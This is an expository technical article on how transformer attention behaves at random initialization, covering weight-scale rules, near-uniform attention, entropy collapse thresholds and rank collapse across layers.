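# Attention at Initialization and Its Effect on Early Transformer Learning

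## Transformers, random initialization and how the starting state is measured

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and combines information from different places in it. Attention is the operation that moves information from one place to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it.

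Large matrices of numbers, called weights, determine what a transformer computes. Training adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. Before the first step, an initialization rule fills the matrices, mostly with random numbers. The untrained transformer's attention layers already combine information in some pattern, and the first updates depend on that pattern.

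### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model replaces each token in the text with its vector. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width, $d$. The base version of the original transformer has a width of 512, and the four sizes of GPT-2 have widths from 768 to 1,600.

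Embeddings carry no information about word order. The original transformer therefore adds a vector of sines and cosines of the token's position to each embedding. GPT models instead learn their position vectors during training. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside each attention layer by an angle that depends on position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another, so a late layer can use what an early layer added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each token's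 vector into one number per vocabulary entry, and these numbers give the probabilities of the next token.

### An attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Write the current token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows for $n$ tokens. Each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It first computes

$$Q = XW_Q,\qquad K = XW_K,\qquad V = XW_V,$$

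which gives every token a query, a key and a value. The head uses queries and keys to decide how much each token receives from each other token, and the values hold what it passes on. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the attention score is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Many papers call this score a logit. A function called the softmax then converts the scores of token $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

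$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If all the scores are equal, every visible token gets the same weight, the state known as uniform attention. Finally the head averages the values using these weights. In matrix form, the whole computation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

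Vaswani and colleagues justify dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ by assuming that the components of a query and a key are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product then has variance $d_k$. In the original model $d_k$ is 64, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8. A key that scores 8 higher than another gets about 3,000 times as much weight ($e^8$), and when one key gets nearly all the weight, the gradients through the softmax are extremely small. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ reduces the standard deviation to 1, and a key that scores 1 higher than another gets only about 2.7 times as much weight. Whether the queries and keys in a real model start with unit variance depends on how its weights were initialized.

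The four matrices act in pairs. The scores determine where a head attends, and they depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. What the head moves from those positions depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_VW_O$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit.

The original transformer has eight heads per layer, each with queries and keys of length 64, so together the heads span the full width of 512. Several heads can attend to different places at once, while a single head would have to blend everything into one average. In code, a layer usually concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one large output matrix. This is mathematically the same as giving each head its own $W_O$ and adding up the outputs, so researchers can study one head at a time.

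A model that predicts the next token must not have access to it. GPT-style models therefore apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their attention weights are zero. The first token can attend only to itself, and the $i$-th token can attend to the first $i$ tokens. Without the mask, as in the encoder of the original transformer, every token can attend to all $n$ tokens in the sequence.

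### Feed-forward layers and normalization

After each attention layer comes a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). It treats every token separately, with the same weights:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

The first matrix typically expands the vector, from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original model, and the second shrinks it again. Between them, the ReLU function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT models use a smoother variant called GELU. MLPs process each token separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

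Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a steady size. For one token's vector $v$, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Training can change $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which normally start at one and zero. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare two places to put this step. If $F$ stands for an attention layer or an MLP, the two designs are

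$$\text{Post-LN:}\quad x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad\qquad \text{Pre-LN:}\quad x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The original transformer is Post-LN. It normalizes the residual stream after adding each layer's output, which returns the stream to a standard size. In a Pre-LN model such as GPT-2, each layer works on a normalized copy of the stream. The stream itself is not normalized between layers, so it can grow as more layers add to it, and the model needs one more normalization at the end.

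### Drawing the starting weights

A network's weights start at random values so that units in the same layer can learn different things. If every weight started at zero, those units would compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network of four hidden units that must separate a ring of points from a disk. After 3,000 passes through the data from a zero start, the four units are still identical and accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The same network reaches 100% accuracy when it starts from random weights.

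The usual method draws each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The remaining choice is its standard deviation, the initialization scale, and the classic rules derive it from a single requirement: signals should neither shrink nor grow as they pass through the layers. Take a unit that sums $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance $\sigma_w^2$. If inputs and weights are independent with mean zero, then

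$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = n_{\text{in}}\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x),$$

and the variance stays constant when $\sigma_w^2 = 1/n_{\text{in}}$. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) attributes this rule to Yann LeCun. Gradients travel backward through the same weights, and for them the same reasoning gives $1/n_{\text{out}}$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs cannot satisfy both. The Xavier rule, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives in this way and which takes its name from Xavier Glorot, settles on the compromise $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$.

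Both derivations leave out the nonlinearity. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) account for ReLU, which removes the negative half of a symmetric signal and with it half of the mean square, so the weights need twice the variance, $2/n_{\text{in}}$. They also show that small errors in scale matter in deep networks because they compound. If each layer rescales the signal by a factor $\beta$, $L$ layers rescale it by $\beta^L$. For an image network with ten convolutional layers and initial weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, they calculate that the gradient reaching the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule.

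GPT models use one fixed scale instead of following this advice. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), the paper on the first GPT, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues write that "a simple weight initialization of N(0, 0.02) was sufficient" because the model uses layer normalization throughout. The notation does not specify whether 0.02 is the variance or the standard deviation. In a copy of the GPT-2 code on DagsHub, 0.02 is the default standard deviation, and biases start at zero. Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, still gives 0.02 as a typical value for query, key and value matrices.

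For a square matrix, with as many inputs as outputs, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Variance of each weight | Standard deviation at width 768 | Standard deviation at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/n_{\text{in}}$ | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Xavier | $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| He | $2/n_{\text{in}}$ | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| GPT | 0.0004, whatever the width | 0.020 | 0.020 |

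The fixed value used in GPT-2 initialization is therefore smaller than LeCun's at widths below 2,500 and larger above that.

GPT-2 corrects for depth with a form of residual scaling. If $N$ layers each add an independent output of equal variance to the residual stream, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $N$. The GPT-2 paper therefore multiplies the starting weights of its residual layers by $1/\sqrt{N}$, which cancels the growth. A model with 12 blocks has 24 such layers, counting attention layers and MLPs separately, so the factor reduces the standard deviation of these weights from 0.02 to about 0.004.

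### Measuring the starting state

Attention entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}.$$

Attention entropy is zero when one token receives all the attention, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, when attention is uniform. With four visible tokens, the maximum is 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. Under a causal mask, the maximum rises along the sequence, so low entropy near the beginning may only reflect how few tokens are visible.

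Token similarity describes the representations instead of the weights. It is the average cosine between the vectors of different tokens in one sequence:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

The value is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) uses a close variant that averages over random draws of the weights before taking the ratio, which simplifies the mathematics.

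The rank of $X$ is the maximum number of linearly independent rows. At rank 1, the end point of what researchers call rank collapse, every token's vector is a multiple of a single vector. Tiny differences between vectors can change the exact rank. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are almost the same but form a matrix of rank 2. Experiments therefore tend to track token similarity or the distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix.

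The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The gradient norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared gradient entries. Comparing the norms for $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ shows which parts of a head receive a strong training signal. Under plain gradient descent, a matrix with a tiny gradient norm hardly changes. The Adam optimizer, which most transformer training uses in some form, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small norm does not necessarily mean a small step under Adam.

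### Seeds, circuits and the induction head

A computer's random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. In most training code, the seed fixes more than the starting weights. In *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026), for example, it sets the initialization, the order of the training data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two runs with different seeds end up different, the starting weights are only one possible cause. To isolate their effect, an experimenter has to change the starting weights and hold everything else fixed.

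Two runs may or may not share a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. In the text "a b c a b", "c" follows the first "b", so "c" is a good guess for what comes after the second. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
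|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Preceding token, added by the first head | – | a | b | c | a |

The first is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the token just before and adds that token's identity to the residual stream, so position 3 holds both "c" and the information that "b" came before it. The second, the induction head, sits in a later layer. At position 5, its query represents the current token, "b", while its keys represent the preceding tokens in the bottom row of the table. The query matches the key at position 3, so the head attends there and copies "c" into the prediction. The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and Elhage and colleagues found that it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

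The architecture does not assign either role to a particular head. Heads in the same layer have the same form and their outputs are added together, so swapping all the matrices of two heads would not change the model's predictions. Before the first training step, the heads differ only in their random initial weights. These weights may matter only for whether training works. In that case, a suitable scale lets signals and gradients through, and every run that trains well learns the same mechanisms, though possibly in different heads. The initial weights may also affect what the model learns, by pushing training toward one mechanism instead of another.

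## Why attention begins close to uniform

A newly initialized head has random query and key matrices, so its attention scores are random too. The head attends more evenly when those scores are closer together, and their spread depends on the variance of the initial weights.

### From weight variance to score spread

Take token vectors that have just passed through layer normalization. Before training, the $d$ entries of each vector have mean 0 and variance 1, so its squared length is $d$. By the variance rule behind the classic initialization schemes, each entry of a query or key then has variance $d\sigma_w^2$. Because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are independent, the product of a query entry and a key entry has mean 0 and variance $(d\sigma_w^2)^2$. The score adds up $d_k$ such products and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$:

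$$\mathrm{Var}(s_{ij}) = \frac{1}{d_k}\cdot d_k\,(d\sigma_w^2)^2 = (d\sigma_w^2)^2.$$

The standard deviation of a score is thus $d\sigma_w^2$. The dimension of the queries and keys cancels, so for a given $\sigma_w$ the number of heads sharing the width doesn't affect the standard deviation. Noci and colleagues prove a version for token vectors of any norm, in which the variance is $\sigma_w^4\lVert x_i\rVert^2\lVert x_j\rVert^2$. Doubling the norm of every token vector would quadruple the typical score, which is one reason normalization matters here.

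In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has width 768 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, attention scores have a standard deviation of $768 \times 0.0004 \approx 0.31$. If the weights' standard deviation stays at 0.02, that of the scores grows in proportion to width, reaching 0.64 in the largest GPT-2 model (width 1,600) and 1.64 at width 4,096. Weights with variance $1/d$ instead give scores a standard deviation of 1 at any width, which is the value Vaswani and colleagues aimed for when they divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

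For small scores, $e^s \approx 1 + s$, and the softmax over $n$ visible tokens becomes

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i\right),$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average of token $i$'s scores. Every attention weight is $1/n$ plus a correction proportional to how far its score lies from the average. When the scores shrink to zero, so do the corrections.

Under a causal mask, token $i$ sees only $i$ tokens, so $1/i$ replaces $1/n$. For four tokens, the attention matrix is then close to

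$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0\\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the attention matrix takes the plain average of everything up to that position. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) call this the prefix-averaging matrix in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*. Chowdhury (2026) uses its older mathematical name, the Cesàro matrix, in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*.

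### The effective number of attended tokens

Attention is close to uniform when scores have a standard deviation of 0.31. A token scoring two standard deviations above the average gets about 1.8 times the weight of a token at the average. The highest of 1,024 random scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average, and its token receives about 0.25% of the attention, compared with an equal share of 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 1, the top token receives about 1.5%, or 15 times an equal share.

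A single number can summarize this unevenness. If a head takes a plain average of $m$ independent values, the variance of the result is $1/m$ of the variance of one value. With unequal weights, the factor is $\sum_j a_{ij}^2$. The head therefore averages as much as if it attended equally to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$$

tokens. This effective number is $n$ for uniform attention and 1 when a single token gets everything. For scores drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $v$, the average of $e^{s}$ is $e^{v/2}$ and the average of $e^{2s}$ is $e^{2v}$. If $n$ is large enough for the sums to lie close to their expected values,

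$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\right)^2}{\sum_j e^{2s_{ij}}} \approx \frac{n^2 e^{v}}{n\,e^{2v}} = n\,e^{-v}.$$

For a query that can see 1,024 tokens, common starting weights give these values:

| Starting weights of queries and keys | Standard deviation of scores | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.02, width 768 | 0.31 | 932 |
| Variance $1/(3d)$, any width | 0.33 | 916 |
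| Standard deviation 0.02, width 1,600 | 0.64 | 680 |
| Variance $1/d$, any width | 1.00 | 377 |

"Near-uniform" therefore describes attention in a small GPT-2 at initialization fairly well, but applies only loosely to a model with weight variance $1/d$. A head in such a model still averages over hundreds of tokens, but it gives some of them many times more weight than others.

Attention entropy is less sensitive to the difference. For the same normally distributed scores, it is about $\log n - v/2$. With 1,024 tokens, the maximum is 6.93, and the two schemes give 6.88 and 6.43. The corresponding count of attended tokens is $e^{H} = n\,e^{-v/2}$, or 977 and 621. This count is close to the one based on squared weights when scores are small, but the two differ more as scores grow because squaring emphasizes the largest weights.

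### How well the approximation holds

Much of the theory of untrained transformers replaces the attention matrix with a uniform one, because expected values of a softmax are hard to compute. Noci and colleagues justify this substitution with a limit theorem. They fix the model's width $d$, initialize the query and key weights with the Xavier rule, and let the key length $d_k$ grow. The weight variance $2/(d+d_k)$ then shrinks, the variance of the scores falls as $1/d_k^2$, and every attention weight over a sequence of $n$ tokens converges to $1/n$ with probability 1. In a numerical test at width 100, with 200 random draws for each key length, the average squared distance from the uniform matrix fell at the predicted rate.

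Real models do not approach this limit as they get bigger, because their key dimension $d_k$ is at most the model width $d$. If $d_k = d$, the Xavier variance is $1/d$, and with normalized inputs the scores keep a standard deviation of 1 however large the model becomes. The theorem shows that small scores give uniform attention, but whether a given model has small scores depends on its weights and inputs.

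A second test by Noci and colleagues supports this. They sampled the weights of small transformers without layer normalization 1,000 times, at width 30 and depths of one to ten layers, and compared the size of the representations with the prediction for uniform attention. The prediction was excellent when the input entries had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{30}$, which by the formula above gives first-layer scores a standard deviation of about 0.03. Inputs with a standard deviation of 1 raise the scores' standard deviation to 1, and the results then differed visibly from the prediction.

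Wang and colleagues checked the masked version in a 48-layer decoder modelled on Llama 2, with width 512, four heads and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Their weights have variance $1/(3d)$, so the scores start with a standard deviation of about one third. For each layer, they averaged the attention matrix over 32 random initializations and measured its distance from the prefix-averaging matrix, relative to the size of that matrix. The deviation was 2.7% in the first layer and 1.2% in the last, with a mean of about 2.1%. If tokens grow more alike in deeper layers, the deviation should decline with depth, because similar tokens have similar keys and so receive similar scores.

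These percentages describe the average over many untrained models, and any single model deviates much more. When scores have a standard deviation of one third, a typical attention weight in one head differs from $1/i$ by about a third of that value, and most of these random differences cancel in the average. Even if every head gave all its attention to one visible token picked at random, each token would still receive $1/i$ when averaged over enough initializations. The measurement by Wang and colleagues therefore supports using the prefix-averaging matrix for expected behaviour, but the evidence that individual heads start out fairly uniform is the size of their scores.

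### Why rotary position encoding makes little difference

Rotary embeddings might seem to break the pattern, since they are designed to make scores depend on distance. With rotated queries and keys, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{i-j}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Chowdhury points out that this has no effect on the distribution of an untrained model's scores. The entries of a key are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and such a vector is equally likely to point in any direction. A rotated key therefore has the same distribution as the original one, whatever the angle. A score between neighbours and a score between tokens 1,000 positions apart have the same mean of zero and the same spread, so neither has an advantage. Distance begins to matter once training has given queries and keys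 preferred directions.

The symmetry is exact for each individual score, but the softmax compares several scores. If two tokens are similar, their scores for a given query are correlated, and rotating their keys by different angles weakens that correlation. When the scores are small, this changes the expected attention weights only slightly.

As a check, Chowdhury initialized a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affects the output at the last position. The resulting profiles with and without rotary embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.99. The test is indirect because the profile also reflects residual connections and the combined effect of all 24 layers. The rotation argument does not apply to GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the token embeddings. The variance formula still holds for its scores because layer normalization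 sets the length of the combined vectors.

### What happens when the scores are large

The approximation $n\,e^{-v}$ cannot hold for all $v$, because it falls below one token when $v$ is large enough. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) analyze the full range of $v$. Their theory covers unmasked attention and is exact in the limit of infinite width and sequence length.

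The analysis starts from the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in statistical physics in 1981. The model describes a system with about $e^N$ possible states, each with an energy drawn at random from a bell curve whose variance is proportional to $N$. The probability of a state with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A hot system moves among a vast number of states, but below a critical temperature it freezes into a few states of very low energy.

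One row of an untrained attention matrix has the same form. The $n$ visible tokens ($T$ in the paper's notation) correspond to the states and their scores to the energies with the sign reversed. Since there are $e^N$ states, $N$ corresponds to $\log n$. To match the physics, the variance of the scores must grow in proportion to $\log n$, so Giorlandino and Goldt write their standard deviation as

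$$\sigma_s = \beta\sqrt{\log n}.$$

Larger query and key weights mean a larger $\beta$, which corresponds to a colder system.

A counting argument shows where the freezing happens. Take normalized, mutually perpendicular tokens, so that the scores of one query are independent, with variance $v = \beta^2\log n$. Ignoring slowly varying factors, about $n\,e^{-s^2/2v}$ tokens have a score near $s$, and each of them adds $e^{s}$ to the denominator of the softmax. Together they add

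$$n\,\exp\!\left(s - \frac{s^2}{2v}\right),$$

which is largest at $s = v$. High scores are rare but carry much more weight, and this is where the two effects balance. The number of tokens near that score is about $n\,e^{-v/2}$, the same count that the entropy gave above. As long as it is large, many tokens share the bulk of the attention. It falls to one when $v = 2\log n$, that is, when $\beta = \sqrt{2}$. Beyond that point the balance lies at a score higher than any that $n$ random draws are likely to produce, so the few highest scores that did occur dominate the sum.

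Giorlandino and Goldt derive the threshold with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered systems, and they allow for tokens that resemble each other. Let $q$ be the average squared length of a token vector divided by $d$, and $p$ the average dot product of two different tokens divided by $d$. The scores that one query gives to two different keys then have covariance $\beta^2\log n \cdot qp$. This shared part raises or lowers all the query's scores together, and a common shift cancels in the softmax. What remains is a variance of $\beta^2 \log n\cdot q(q-p)$. Setting it equal to $2\log n$ gives the critical value

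$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}.$$

Layer normalization fixes $q$ at 1, which makes $p$ the token similarity. The threshold $\beta_c$ is then $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, for perpendicular tokens and 2 at a token similarity of 0.5, so it is lowest in the first layer, where tokens are least alike. Without normalization, token vectors that grow longer from layer to layer would lower the threshold, since doubling both $q$ and $p$ halves $\beta_c$.

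The two sides of the threshold differ in the inverse participation ratio, the sum of squared attention weights $Y = \sum_j a_{ij}^2$, which is one over the effective number of tokens. For infinitely long sequences its average is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 0, & \beta < \beta_c,\\[2pt] 1 - \beta_c/\beta, & \beta > \beta_c.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the effective number of tokens grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. Individual weights can still differ a lot, so "uniform" here means that no small group of tokens dominates. Above the threshold, the effective number stays finite however long the sequence is. At $\beta = 1.8$ with perpendicular tokens, $Y$ is about 0.21, which corresponds to roughly five tokens. At twice the threshold, $Y$ is one half, which corresponds to two tokens.

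This is entropy collapse at initialization. The random weights determine which tokens receive the attention, regardless of how useful those tokens are for the task. Entropy collapse can also develop during training in a model that started out well. To see whether training can undo the initial collapse, Giorlandino and Goldt trained one-layer models of width 768 to fill in hidden words in TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and varied only the scale of the query and key weights. Models with small weights learned, but in those with large weights, attention entropy soon fell close to zero and the test loss stayed high. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth partly relieved the problem, so the outcome depends on the optimizer as well as the initialization.

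They also trained a 12-layer model from $\beta = 1.8$, keeping it shallow so that rank collapse could not explain a failure. Training failed at all three residual connection strengths they tried. A stronger residual connection preserves the differences between tokens, but it doesn't change where the heads attend. In the full theory, the threshold therefore forms one border of the trainable region in a diagram with residual strength as the other axis.

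### Finite sequences and common settings

For finite sequences, the change is gradual. The denominator of the softmax stays close to its expected value up to $\beta_c$, but its fluctuations stop following a bell curve at $\beta_c/2$. Their size depends on the sum of $e^{2s}$, in which every score counts double, so a few large scores dominate this sum at half the $\beta$ at which they dominate the denominator. The formula $n\,e^{-v}$ contains the same sum and becomes unreliable at the same point. Giorlandino and Goldt expect their predictions to be accurate below $\beta_c/2$ and to become less accurate between $\beta_c/2$ and $\beta_c$. Their simulations with 1,024 tokens show this gradual change, and even with 100,000 tokens the measured inverse participation ratio deviates from the theory near the threshold.

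A long-sequence theory does not apply to the first tokens in a causal model, because they attend to too little of the sequence. In a 50-layer causal model with sequences of about 200 tokens, the theory predicted token similarity well for the last 50 positions and poorly for the first 50.

For perpendicular tokens, the threshold is a score standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\log n}$. For 1,024 tokens, this is about 3.7, and the crossover begins at about 1.9. The small GPT-2, at 0.31, and models with weight variance $1/d$, at 1, are both well below the crossover. At width 768, the query and key weights would need a standard deviation of about 0.07, three and a half times GPT-2's value, to reach the threshold. The threshold rises slowly with context length, to about 4.9 for 131,072 tokens, so a model with a fixed spread of scores moves further from entropy collapse as its context grows.

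Increasing a model's width can make its initial attention less uniform. If the standard deviation of the weights stays at 0.02 as the model gets wider, scores over 1,024 tokens enter the crossover at a width of about 4,700 and reach the threshold at about 9,300. Scaling the variance of the weights as $1/d$ avoids this by keeping the spread of the scores the same at every width.

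## How stacked attention layers make tokens alike

A head that attends uniformly gives every token the same average. One such layer on its own would make all tokens identical. Untrained heads are only close to uniform, and a transformer also has skip connections (the additions that form the residual stream), normalization and feed-forward layers, so its tokens become alike more gradually. This matters for training because a head that receives identical tokens produces the same output wherever it attends, which leaves its query and key weights with almost no gradient.

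### A single layer

Suppose the $n$ tokens in a sequence are perpendicular unit vectors, and a head without a mask gives token $i$ the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Random value weights preserve angles on average, so they can be ignored here. The head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$, and its squared length is $\sum_j a_{ij}^2 = 1/n_{\text{eff}}$. The outputs for two different tokens $i$ and $k$ have the dot product $\sum_j a_{ij}a_{kj}$. This is about $1/n$, because the random deviations in the two rows are nearly independent and cancel. If the scores have variance $v$, the cosine between the two outputs is therefore

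$$\frac{1/n}{1/n_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx e^{-v}.$$

In the smallest GPT-2, whose attention scores start with a standard deviation of 0.31, one attention layer raises the cosine similarity between tokens from 0 to 0.91. With weight variance $1/d$, it rises to 0.37. The second layer receives tokens that are already similar, so its attention is more uniform and averages them more strongly.

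### Attention without skip connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this process can run. They split the token matrix into a part that all tokens share and a part $R$ that holds their differences:

$$X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R.$$

Write $W = W_QW_K^\top$. The scores, before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, are then

$$XWX^\top = \mathbf{1}x^\top W x\mathbf{1}^\top + RWx\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}x^\top W R^\top + RWR^\top.$$

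The first two terms are constant along each row, so the softmax cancels them. The third term is the same for every query. If it were the only one left, all tokens would have the same attention weights and identical outputs. Only $RWR^\top$ makes the rows of the attention matrix differ, and it is quadratic in $R$. These differences in attention multiply values that differ only through $R$, so the new difference matrix is cubic in the old one. If the tokens' differences halve, the next layer's output differences fall to an eighth.

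For $L$ layers of $H$ heads, let $b$ be an upper bound on $\lVert W_QW_K^\top\rVert_1\,\lVert W_VW_O\rVert_{1,\infty}$ that holds for every head, and let $c = 4bH/\sqrt{d_k}$. The theorem states

$$\lVert R_L\rVert_{1,\infty} \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\lVert R_0\rVert_{1,\infty}^{\,3^L}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the largest absolute column sum of a matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{1,\infty}$ is the geometric mean of its largest absolute column sum and its largest absolute row sum. Multiplying both sides by $\sqrt{c}$ gives a simpler form:

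$$\sqrt{c}\,\lVert R_L\rVert_{1,\infty} \le \left(\sqrt{c}\,\lVert R_0\rVert_{1,\infty}\right)^{3^L}.$$

If the quantity in brackets starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. Dong and colleagues call this doubly exponential convergence, because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

The theorem holds for any weights, random or trained, but only for attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward layers. Its bound shrinks only if $\sqrt{c}\,\lVert R_0\rVert_{1,\infty}$ is below 1, so both the weights and the initial differences must be small. Realistic models are far from meeting this condition. For example, in the smallest GPT-2 at initialization, $c$ is well above 1, and $\lVert R_0\rVert_{1,\infty}$ is in the hundreds for 128 normalized tokens.

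Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The differences between token vectors shrank rapidly with depth, relative to the vectors' size, and they concluded that their condition is stricter than necessary.

### Adding skip connections

With skip connections, each token keeps its old vector and adds the attention output to it. Noci and colleagues follow the effect of this through the layers with two sums:

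$$N = \sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2, \qquad C = \sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot x_j.$$

They assume uniform attention, no normalization, linear feed-forward layers and value weights of variance $1/d$. Each attention layer multiplies its output by a residual strength $\alpha$ before adding it. Under uniform attention, all tokens receive the same vector. Its expected squared length is $\alpha^2$ times that of the average token, or $\alpha^2 C/n^2$, and it is on average perpendicular to what is already there. Adding it to all $n$ tokens gives, in expectation,

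$$C \leftarrow (1+\alpha^2)\,C, \qquad N \leftarrow N + \alpha^2\,\frac{C}{n}.$$

A linear feed-forward layer multiplies both sums by the same factor and so has no effect on similarity. If all tokens have the same expected length, their average correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{C-N}{(n-1)N}.$$

Take $n$ perpendicular unit vectors, so that $C$ and $N$ both start at $n$, and let $\alpha = 1$. Then $C$ doubles in each layer and reaches $2^L n$, while $N$ reaches $n + 2^L - 1$. The correlation after $L$ attention layers is

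$$\rho_L = \frac{2^L-1}{n+2^L-1}.$$

For any other fixed strength, $(1+\alpha^2)^L$ replaces $2^L$. With 128 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Number of attention layers $L$ | Correlation with $\alpha^2 = 1$ | Correlation with $\alpha^2 = 1/L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.498 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.970 | 0.012 |
| 24 | 0.99999 | 0.013 |

At full strength, 12 layers are enough to make the tokens nearly parallel. Every layer adds the same vector to all tokens, so the distance between any two of them does not change. After 12 layers, each token is its original unit vector plus a shared vector with an expected squared length of $4095/128 \approx 32$. The differences between tokens are small compared with this shared vector.

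Real tokens do not start out perpendicular, since texts repeat words. For an initial correlation $\rho_0$ and $G = (1+\alpha^2)^L$, the recursions give

$$1-\rho_L = (1-\rho_0)\,\frac{n}{n+(G-1)\left(1+(n-1)\rho_0\right)}.$$

If 128 tokens start with a correlation of 0.1, twelve layers raise it to 0.998 with $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.23 with $\alpha^2 = 1/L$.

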